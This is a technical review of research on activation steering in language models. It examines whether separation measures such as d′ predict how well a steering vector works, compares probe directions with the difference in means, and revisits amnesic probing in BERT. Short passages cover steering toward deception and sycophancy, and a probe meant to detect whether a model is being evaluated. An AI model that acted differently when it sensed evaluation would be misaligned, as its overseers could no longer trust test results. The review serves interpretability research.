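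On multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the gain over no steering achieved by the best layer in the full search. The best of the top three layers, chosen on separate validation questions, achieved 97%. Some results were much worse. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, steering with the top three layers raised the share of answers showing the behaviour from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer raised it to 0.96. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the top layers lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.82.

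The objection about length applies less to these results. Hundia and colleagues chose the best of five strengths separately at each layer, so a short vector could get a larger multiplier.

However, they don't compare d′ with a simpler rule for choosing layers. In the Llama and Qwen models, nearly all the best layers were between 11 and 18. Three layers picked at random from the 22 would include at least one from that range 76% of the time, and a fixed choice such as layers 12, 15 and 18 always would. Without such a baseline, it isn't clear how much of the 97% is due to d′ and how much to many middle layers steering about equally well. The test sets also had only 50 questions, so the median accuracy gap of 0.02 between the top three layers and the best layer amounts to one question.

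Hundia and colleagues then repeated the experiment with open-ended text. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, and built vectors from activations at three places. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the steered replies for the behaviour and for fluency, and the researchers discarded settings that produced too much broken text. The table gives their scores, which run from 0 to 1, and an average gain calculated here from the scores for the 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

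| Source of the activations | Highest d′ over layers | Gain recovered, top layer | Gain recovered, top three | Average gain at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 1.2–6.9 | 89% | 100% | 0.54 |
| Last token before the reply | 5.2–29.3 | 80% | 99% | 0.60 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.9–4.0 | 33% | 90% | 0.36 |

Choosing among three layers usually works well with any of these sources, but it sometimes fails in ways the medians don't show. With activations from the last token before the reply, the top three layers raised Llama's hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.60, while the best layer raised it to 0.97. A short search guided by d′ is still a sensible way to save computing time, as long as the researcher checks the steered output and widens the search if the results are poor.

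### Judging individual outputs

If the line separates behaviours cleanly, the position of a single activation should also show whether steering worked on that example. Hundia and colleagues steered each model, then ran its output through the model again without steering. They checked whether the activation fell on the side of the midpoint that matched the behaviour in the output. They scored the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing.

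In multiple-choice questions, for the three behaviours whose highest d′ was between 5 and 10, the coefficient was 0.92 or higher in all but one case, where it was undefined because steering had produced the behaviour on every question. For the two behaviours whose highest d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5, it was between −0.07 and 0.30. This is what the separation argument predicts, but it is a test of reading an answer the model had already given, since the activation came from the answer letter itself.

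The method mostly failed in open-ended text, where most of the coefficients were near chance, even for vectors with a d′ above 10. Those vectors came from the last token before the reply, whereas the test activations came from the reply itself. A direction that separates activations at one position may not separate them at another. A high d′ can therefore help to choose a layer for open-ended steering without helping to judge whether a particular reply shows the behaviour.

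### A study of 50 behaviours that found no relation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. The correlation between separation and steering quality was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so the true correlation is unlikely to be as strong as those that Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

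But as Bas and Novak describe it, their measure of separation isn't d′ or SNR. They describe it as the average difference between the activations of positive and negative examples, and mention no division by the within-class spread. Elsewhere they describe it as the difference between the two sets' trait scores, which are ratings of text, not of activations.

Leaving out the spread could be enough to produce the null result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same model family and size, the squared gap alone correlated with steerability at −0.03 on the personality datasets, while SNR correlated at 0.70. The comparison isn't exact, because those figures pool all layers and Bas and Novak used only one. The unnormalised gap also depends on the sample size. Bas and Novak observed that it shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved.

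They also scored behaviour differently. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each open-ended reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and they used the average rating to measure steering quality. This average measures the level of the trait, whereas steerability measures the change per unit of strength. Suppose steering raises one trait from 10 to 60 and another from 80 to 85. The second trait has the higher average rating, even though steering changed it much less. As the strength increased, ratings rose and then fell, and the text became less coherent, so the average also depends on which strengths it covers.

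Either difference could explain the conflict, and the published results can't show which one does. The study is good evidence against using the raw gap to predict ratings of steered text, but it didn't test whether d′ or SNR predicts steerability.

The relationship between d′ and steering may really be weaker in open-ended text, so it would be premature to dismiss the null result as a measurement error. The experiments by Hundia and colleagues are weak evidence for this. In multiple choice, their three behaviours with high d′ gained an average of 0.48 at the best layer, compared with 0.20 for the two with low d′. In open-ended text, with activations averaged over the reply, hallucination gained about 0.72 in every model although its highest d′ was only 1.7 to 3.1, while sycophancy gained about 0.51 with a highest d′ of 4.0 to 6.9. d′ therefore ranked these two in the wrong order, though five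 behaviours are too few to establish a pattern and the scores have a ceiling. A much better test would be to calculate d′ for all 50 of Bas and Novak's behaviours and compare it with the change in ratings at modest steering strengths.

### Raising separation without improving steering

Almost all the supporting evidence compares datasets or layers with the method of collecting activations held fixed. In the open-ended experiments, taking activations just before the reply instead of averaging over it raised the highest d′ several-fold for most behaviours, but the average gain rose only from 0.54 to 0.60. So if one method gives a d′ of 15 and another gives 5, that doesn't show which vector will steer better.

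Braun and colleagues varied the method more systematically, building vectors from seven types of prompt for each of their 36 behaviours. Some prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five worked examples. These additions made the activation differences much more consistent. For most behaviours, when the prompts had instructions but no answer letter, a vector built from as few as ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one built from 500. Yet no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and the average share of answers moved the wrong way ranged from 29% to 43% across the prompt types.

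If every positive example contains the same instruction, the instruction adds the same component to every activation difference. This can make the differences agree even if that component doesn't affect the answers to later questions. Braun acknowledges that the comparison may have favoured the vectors built from plain questions, because all the vectors were tested on plain questions.

Vectors for the same behaviour, derived from different types of prompt, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, though they were about equally effective. If the model stored each behaviour along one line and every method recovered it, the similarities would all be close to 1. Braun suggests that each vector is a different straight-line approximation to a more complicated representation, and that behaviours are hard to steer when no such approximation is good.

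On that account, separation and steerability may have a common cause. If a model represents a behaviour in a simple way, its activations would form well-separated clusters and it would also respond well to steering, so d′ would predict steering success without causing it. Researchers could still use d′ to compare behaviours under a fixed method, but rewriting the examples to increase d′ wouldn't necessarily give a better vector. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change how a model represents a behaviour while keeping everything else the same. Braun considers this infeasible at present because researchers can't identify or control the true representation.

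## The case that the best separator is not the best direction to push along

Researchers can also raise d by changing the direction instead of rewriting the examples. The Fisher discriminant, which corrects the difference in means for within-class covariance, has the highest d of any direction on a given set of activations. Yet in several direct comparisons, adding the plain difference in means steers the model better than adding the Fisher discriminant or a trained probe's direction, even though the difference in means separates the classes less well.

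### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a classifier's weights can be a poor guide to where a brain signal comes from. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, which are equally large even though the second sensor picks up no brain signal. In another example, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

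Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the data. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A filter has to amplify the signal and also cancel noise, and cancelling noise pulls it away from the pattern. To get the pattern from a filter w, they multiply it by the covariance matrix of all the data, Σ_h:

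pattern ∝ Σ_h w

Sadeghi and Becker apply this formula to the Fisher discriminant. The covariance of all the activations is the within-class covariance plus a term for the class difference, Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples with the concept. Multiplying by the Fisher discriminant gives

Σ_h Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracket is a scalar, so the result points along Δμ. The Fisher discriminant is therefore the concept's filter, and the difference in means is its pattern. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and the pattern describes how activations change when the concept is present, so the pattern looks like the better vector to add.

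### An example with two coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the class averages differ by Δμ = (2, 0), and the within-class covariance is

Σ = [[4.25, 4], [4, 4.25]]

Each coordinate contains shared noise with variance 4 and its own noise with variance 0.25. Only the first coordinate differs between the classes.

| Direction | Unit vector | Gap | Within-class spread | d | AUROC |
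|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.728, −0.685) | 1.46 | 0.51 | 2.87 | 0.98 |

The Fisher discriminant lies 43° from the difference in means. Projecting onto it instead shrinks the gap between the means by only about a quarter and cuts the spread by three-quarters, because subtracting the second coordinate removes nearly all the shared noise. This makes it a far better detector. But pushing activations along it lowers the second coordinate almost as much as it raises the first, although the concept has no effect on the second coordinate.

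### What the later layers respond to

Whether that matters depends on the rest of the network. Let f be the output of interest, such as a logit difference, and let g be its gradient, a vector that records how much f changes when each coordinate of the activation increases slightly. For a small push of strength α along w,

change in f ≈ α (g·w)

A push along either direction can change the output more, because the gradient g depends on the later layers and Cohen's d does not. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, then g = (1, 0), and a push of one unit changes the output by 1 along the difference in means and by 0.73 along the Fisher discriminant. If the later layers subtract the second coordinate from the first, then g = (1, −1), and the same push changes the output by 1 along the difference in means and by 1.41 along the Fisher discriminant.

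This weakens the theoretical case. A network that detects the concept efficiently also has to cancel the shared noise, so its gradient could resemble the Fisher discriminant, and the best separator would then also be the best push. But adding the difference in means at full length changes an activation as the concept does on average, so later layers that respond to the concept in ordinary text should also respond to this push. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Fisher discriminant. If the later layers added the two coordinates, with g = (1, 1), a unit push along the Fisher discriminant would change the output by only 0.04.

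### How hard to push

A fair comparison also needs a rule for how far to push along each direction. One option is to push by equal lengths, as in the example. Another, which Marks and Tegmark introduced for their steering experiments, is to push far enough to move the average projection of examples without the concept to the average projection of those with it. This second rule gives a shorter push to directions further from the difference in means. In the example, the push is 2 along the difference in means but only 1.46 along the Fisher discriminant. With g = (1, 0), these pushes change the output by 2 and 1.06, so the Fisher discriminant appears to steer about half as well as the difference in means, compared with about three-quarters as well when the pushes have equal lengths.

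Sadeghi and Becker instead compared directions at equal side effects. They steered each model on 200 sentences from Wikipedia that had nothing to do with the concept, and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same and increases as they move apart:

K = average over sentences of Σ_v p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p_T(v))

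Here p₀(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities of token v without and with steering. They adjusted the strength of each push until K reached the same small value, so no direction could score well just by disturbing the model more.

For small pushes, K is approximately ½α²(wᵀFw), where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions on neutral text are to changes in each direction. Fixing K therefore makes the steering effect proportional to

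(g·w) / √(wᵀFw)

This has the same form as d = (Δμ·w)/√(wᵀΣw), and the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives the maximum. The best direction to push along for a fixed side effect is F⁻¹g, if F has an inverse, while the best separator is Σ⁻¹Δμ. The two formulas share no terms, so the directions will coincide only if training has shaped the network that way, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Varying the direction in three models

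Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between the filter and the pattern:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ corrects strongly for within-class covariance, and as λ grows the direction approaches the difference in means. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 4.25, and λ = τ gives a direction 25° from the difference in means, with d = 1.67. They tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the difference in means itself. They did this in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just under halfway through each model.

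For truthfulness, they computed the directions from answers to half of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common falsehoods, and steered the models on the other half. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering prompt was the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words compared with eight negative ones.

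The best separators had λ close to τ and held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Under the normal model, these AUROCs correspond to a d of about 2.5 to 2.9 for the best separators and 0.4 to 1.7 for the difference in means. For both concepts in all three models, the directions that steered most strongly were much closer to the difference in means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

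For truthfulness, pushing along the good separator at λ = τ had less effect than pushing along the difference in means with the same side effect. It had 21% of the effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No other direction clearly beat the difference in means. The largest improvement was 9.6%, in Qwen, just under the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance.

The sentiment results are weaker evidence that the best separator is not the best direction to push along. Pushing along the best separator had 99% to 111% of the effect of pushing along the difference in means, but directions between the two had more effect than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose one of these directions using half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, it had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference in means.

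In Gemma, the most striking case, the difference in means hardly separated the classes, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it steered both concepts. Discarding directions with a low d would have thrown out a useful steering vector.

### Why the separators steered weakly

Sadeghi and Becker tried to predict these results from a simple assumption: only the part of a push that lies along the difference in means changes the behaviour. This amounts to assuming that g points along Δμ. The effect of w_λ, relative to that of the difference in means, should then be

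(relative strength allowed by the side-effect budget) × (cosine similarity of w_λ with Δμ)

At λ = τ, the cosine similarity was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predictions for truthfulness were 38% in LLaMA and 33% in Qwen, above the measured 21% and 25%.

The assumption works less well elsewhere. In Gemma, it predicted 33% for truthfulness, but the true figure was 64%. Sadeghi and Becker think that Gemma's difference in means contains a large component that neither separates nor steers, which lowers its cosine similarity with every other direction. For sentiment, the measured effects at λ = τ exceeded the predictions in every model, so components perpendicular to the difference in means probably steer as well.

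The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions. These correlations are weaker evidence for the assumption than they seem, because all 14 directions lie on one path and the steering effect rises along most of it. The size of the errors is a better test, and it shows that the assumption holds well for truthfulness in two models and only roughly otherwise.

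### Matching the texts

The activations used to find each direction came from different texts than the steering prompts. For sentiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. A direction might separate well and steer badly because it was found on text unlike the steering prompts. To check, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table gives the range of λ/τ values that were best, or too close to the best to tell apart, for separating and for steering. A value of ∞ is the difference in means. The last columns give the steering effect at λ = τ relative to that of the difference in means.

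| Concept and model | Best separation, original | Best steering, original | Best separation, matched | Best steering, matched | Effect at τ, original | Effect at τ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 1–3 | 100–316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 1–3 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.3–1 | 3–10 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
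| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 32 | 100–316 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 3–10 | 32–316 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 3 | 10–∞ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best range for steering was still closer to the difference in means in all six cases. For sentiment, the advantage of in-between directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen, so it seems to have come largely from the mismatch.

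For sentiment, pushing along the good separators now appears to have a much weaker effect, but the last column exaggerates this. With the matched texts, the best separators moved to between 3τ and 32τ, so the effect at τ no longer describes them. In LLaMA, the best separator was at 32τ, fairly close to the directions that steered best.

Truthfulness in Gemma is an exception to the idea that the difference in means is the safer choice. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ separated much better than the difference in means and also steered 1.3 times as strongly. Its steering was relatively stronger because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference in means from 0.56 to 0.19, not because the separator improved.

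### Other layers and a third concept

The general pattern holds at other layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten layers in each model, and in 59 of 60 combinations the best range for steering lay further towards the difference in means than the best range for separating. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference in means didn't steer truthfulness at all. The two ranges overlapped in four of the other 59. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the 60 results are not independent.

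The relative effect of steering with the best separator varies more. For sentiment, it was 71% to 172% of the effect of steering with the difference in means, depending on the layer and model. For truthfulness, it was 16% to 70% in the layers of LLaMA and Qwen where steering worked reasonably well.

For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker measured how steering changed the models' answers. They asked 4,000 factual questions and built directions for "unknown", meaning that none of a model's six attempts at a question was correct. They then steered towards "unknown" and counted how many uncertain wrong answers became "I don't know". The difference in means increased abstention on these questions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best separator increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and random directions with the same side effect increased it by 7, 9 and 1.

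So the choice of direction made almost no difference in two of the three models. Truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, where the gap was widest, may be an unusually strong case. The KL budget is also only a partial control, because two pushes that change neutral text equally can disrupt answers to questions by different amounts.

### Carrying directions between models

Probes and pushes also transfer differently between models. Suppose a linear map predicts model B's activations from model A's, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. Under this map, adding δ to h_A corresponds to adding Mδ to h_B, so a push is transferred by multiplying it by M. A transferred probe has to give each text the same score as the original, w·h_A, which requires a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting this map into w·h_A gives (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the new probe direction is Nᵀw.

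Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text. When they used the push formula to carry Gemma's difference in means into LLaMA and Qwen, steering with it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own difference in means. When they used the probe formula instead, steering had between −13% and 7% of that effect. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC with the probe formula, but at most 17% with the push formula.

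The same reasoning explains how the Fisher discriminant and the difference in means are related. If a researcher transforms the activations so that within-class variation is equal in every direction, the two point the same way. Converting that direction back to the original coordinates gives the difference in means if it is treated as a push, and the Fisher discriminant if it is treated as a probe.

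Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC when carried between models, while the difference in means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. AUROC slightly overstates how robust the probes are because it changes slowly near 1. They kept 65% to 79% of their d′. Sadeghi and Becker note that the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

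### Earlier comparisons with trained probes

The regularised family can be calculated in closed form, but most researchers train their probes. In 2023, Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* compared the difference in means with the weights of a logistic-regression probe for steering selected attention heads towards truthful answers. Bajwa and Poesio recount that the difference in means worked clearly better. Marks and Tegmark also found that it steered better, in their case for true and false statements. In their 7-billion-parameter model it classified worse than logistic regression, but in larger models it classified about as well.

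Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering and detection methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. They chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions. On the other half, a language model scored each reply for how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. They took the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a push that ruined the text scored badly even if the reply strongly expressed the concept. The difference in means was among the best detectors, so trained probes don't always separate concepts better. Sadeghi and Becker summarise the comparison as showing that the two directions can detect equally well but steer differently.

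Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) go too far when they call probe directions "causally inert" in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered answers about climate policy towards four values, including social justice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe weights and the difference in means for each value were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.09.

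But Pan and colleagues' own steering results, from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, contradict the description. Judges found that replies steered with probes emphasised the intended value more than unsteered replies did in 55.5% of comparisons, compared with 55.2% for replies steered with the difference in means. The difference in means did better only after they corrected for overlap between the four directions, which reduced unwanted effects on the other values.

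The low cosine similarities may also come from using different examples. The probes separated questions that involved a value from questions that didn't, while the difference in means compared the same questions with and without an instruction to emphasise the value. Directions fitted to different contrasts can be perpendicular even when the same method produces both.

### Three behaviours in one model

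Bajwa and Poesio avoided that problem by fitting logistic regression and the difference in means to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the same examples of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They also trained an attention probe, a version of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token. They tested detection on new datasets and measured steering mainly by how far it moved the model's yes-or-no verdicts about conversations.

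Logistic regression was best at detecting high-stakes situations, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737 for the difference in means. But pushing along the difference in means had the largest effect, shifting the verdicts by 1.34, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression at the same setting. The pattern was similar for deception, although the difference in means was the better detector on one of the two new datasets.

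The difference in means may steer better partly because it was pushed harder. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction by the gap between its class averages, which gives a shorter push to directions further from the difference in means. They did not compare the directions at equal levels of side effects. In the high-stakes test, the coherence of the model's replies fell steadily from 7.2 to 3.9 out of ten as they increased the push along the difference in means, but barely changed for the other directions. They also chose to steer at the layers where the difference in means had the largest effect, which they acknowledge as a mild bias.

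For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The difference in means was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, but the attention probe was the best direction to push along. Pushing along the attention probe shifted verdicts by 0.77 at the strongest setting, while the difference in means had erratic effects that were strongly negative at half that strength.

This reversal probably has more to do with which tokens each method used than with the methods themselves. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and usually differed only in the last word. The difference in means that detected best came from the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. They steered with a version averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the difference, whereas the attention probe had learned to focus on the word that differed.

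The reversal also depends on how steering is measured. When the model wrote its own replies, the averaged difference in means raised the sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.4 out of ten, at the same strength where it had pushed the verdicts the wrong way. The other two directions had little effect. But coherence fell to 4.2 at that strength, so this result doesn't clearly favour the difference in means either. The sycophancy results are too inconsistent to show that a filter is the better direction to push along for some behaviours.

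### How separation can predict steering across concepts

These results need not conflict with the correlations between separation and steerability, because the experiments here compare different directions for the same concept at the same layer. The correlational studies mostly used one method for computing the direction, the difference in means, and compared datasets or layers.

The two-coordinate example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a second concept has the same noise but twice the difference in means, Δμ = (4, 0), and that the later layers use only the first coordinate. For each concept, the table gives d and the change in output from a push equal in length to the difference in means.

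| Concept | Direction | d | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δμ = (2, 0) | Difference in means | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Δμ = (2, 0) | Fisher discriminant | 2.87 | 1.46 |
| Δμ = (4, 0) | Difference in means | 1.94 | 4.00 |
| Δμ = (4, 0) | Fisher discriminant | 5.74 | 2.91 |

The concept with the higher d steers better with either type of direction, but within each concept, the Fisher discriminant has a higher d than the difference in means and steers worse. Changing the concept changes how strongly the model represents it, which affects both separation and steering. Switching from the difference in means to the Fisher discriminant reduces the noise in the projections, which helps only with separation.

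A researcher can therefore use d to shortlist layers when the method for finding the direction is fixed, but not to choose between a probe and the difference in means at the same layer. That choice requires steering with both and comparing the outputs at equal side effects. Comparing d between models is also risky. The difference in means separated true from false answers better in LLaMA than in Gemma, but steering with it moved the answer margin less in LLaMA (0.33) than in Gemma (0.56). Gemma's side-effect budget was about 50% larger, but for small pushes the effect grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so the larger budget would explain only about a third of the gap.

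## The case that a model can encode a concept cleanly without using it

A direction can separate two classes almost perfectly and have no effect on the model's output. Cohen's d measures information in the activations, but later layers may respond to only part of it. On this view, a high score shows that the activations contain information about the concept, or about something that varies with it, but not whether the model uses that information.

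Suppose a concept c is 1 in some texts and −1 in others, and that activations have three coordinates:

h = (c + noise, 0, c + noise)

The noise is independent in the two coordinates and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The later layers compute

f = 2h₂ + h₃

The first and third coordinates each separate the classes with d = 10. Deleting the third makes f zero in every text, while deleting the first leaves f unchanged. The two coordinates have the same distribution, so no separation score could show which one f depends on.

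Real models can easily contain information of this kind. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the result of an early computation can remain in the activations long after any layer last used it. Barez and colleagues warn that probes can detect these leftover results.

A probe can also succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a likely case in Nemotron3-49B, where a direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts was used to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. The prompts told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. With projections averaged over the whole prompt, the middle and late layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, an honesty benchmark. The direction therefore separated MASK questions from conversations, but in the reverse order from the mathematics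 and trivia benchmarks used to set the threshold.

If a direction tracked evaluation itself, projections onto it should shift the same way on every benchmark. The benchmarks also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, so the projections probably reflect one of these differences.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for unused information in BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides. They tested six properties of a word, including its part of speech and whether it begins or ends a phrase. For each property, they followed five steps:

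1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's final activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
3. Pass the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.
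4. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and measure accuracy again.
5. Supply the correct labels as extra inputs, retrain the word predictor, and check whether accuracy recovers.

The fifth step tests whether the procedure removed only the property. If accuracy stays low with the labels restored, the deleted directions must have contained something else the model needed.

The table gives the results in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

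| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
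| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that BERT encodes without using. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. By contrast, removing basic part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is. They found a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and the model's accuracy at predicting words after the property was removed. This is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be statistically significant. The probe accuracies are also hard to compare, because some properties are easier to guess than others. The probe for types of name is the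 most accurate of the six, but it is only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, while the probe for grammatical roles is 65 points more accurate.

The phrase-boundary result is too narrow to show that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues altered only the final activations, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. BERT could also see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy.

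With the word hidden, as in BERT's original training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Information about phrase boundaries therefore looks slightly useful when the word is hidden, but unused when the word is visible.

### Removing less along with the property

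INLP can delete far more than the property it targets. To hide grammatical roles, it removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing a similar number of random directions already reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words to 12%, so the further fall to 7% is weak evidence that the model uses grammatical roles.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes a small subspace, and provably leaves no linear information about the property.

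The two-coordinate example from the comparison of separators shows why INLP has to delete so many more directions. Deleting the difference in means makes the class averages equal, so d is zero along every remaining direction. Deleting the Fisher discriminant instead leaves part of the class difference, with a d of 0.48 along the remaining direction. INLP deletes directions fitted by classifiers, so each round can also leave some of the difference behind.

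The table gives word accuracy after each kind of removal, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repetition, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, since random removal did more damage than removing the property. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three. They also passed the recovery test more convincingly. After mean projection of grammatical roles, restoring the labels brought accuracy to 96.8%, compared with 87.1% after INLP. (Retraining with the labels can raise accuracy above the original 94%.)

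The rerun strengthens the evidence that BERT uses grammar to predict words, but it greatly reduces the estimated effect. Removing grammatical roles lowered prediction accuracy by 87 points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Grammatical roles were originally the most damaging property to remove, narrowly ahead of detailed parts of speech, but with the newer methods, removing detailed parts of speech did two to three times as much damage.

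Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries, because the data weren't available and they expected little from the test. The original result is still informative because INLP's main fault is that it removes too much, which can make an unimportant property look important. INLP is much less likely to make an important property look unimportant, unless later computation relies on nonlinear traces that a linear probe misses.

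### Invented names and JSON

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the tendency of language models to invent facts. All five authors work at a company, Alomana, and most of their experiments use 20 to 55 questions per condition.

Researchers asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model from Google, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. Even so, the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

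Some of this separation may come from unfamiliar spelling. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But a single attention head also distinguished obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model seems to encode how familiar a name is.

Adding the difference in means to the model's activations made it refuse less often and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues don't report the size of this effect. The result also isn't evidence that the model ignores the direction, because adding it did change the output, even if the change was the opposite of what was intended.

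Their evidence that the information is unused is that deleting the detection component for "Norlandia" hardly changed the model's prediction of the next token, the fragment "Nor". They illustrate only this one case, and later parts of the answer could still have changed.

Another detection direction did steer the model. Galeone and colleagues built it from the model's output vectors, which determine each token's logit. They averaged the vectors for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 lowered the fabrication rate from about 70% to about 40%, without causing refusals on 50 real questions. The paper's title therefore overstates the failure. Sadeghi and Becker also found that their probe for "unknown" steered two of three models about as well as the difference in means did.

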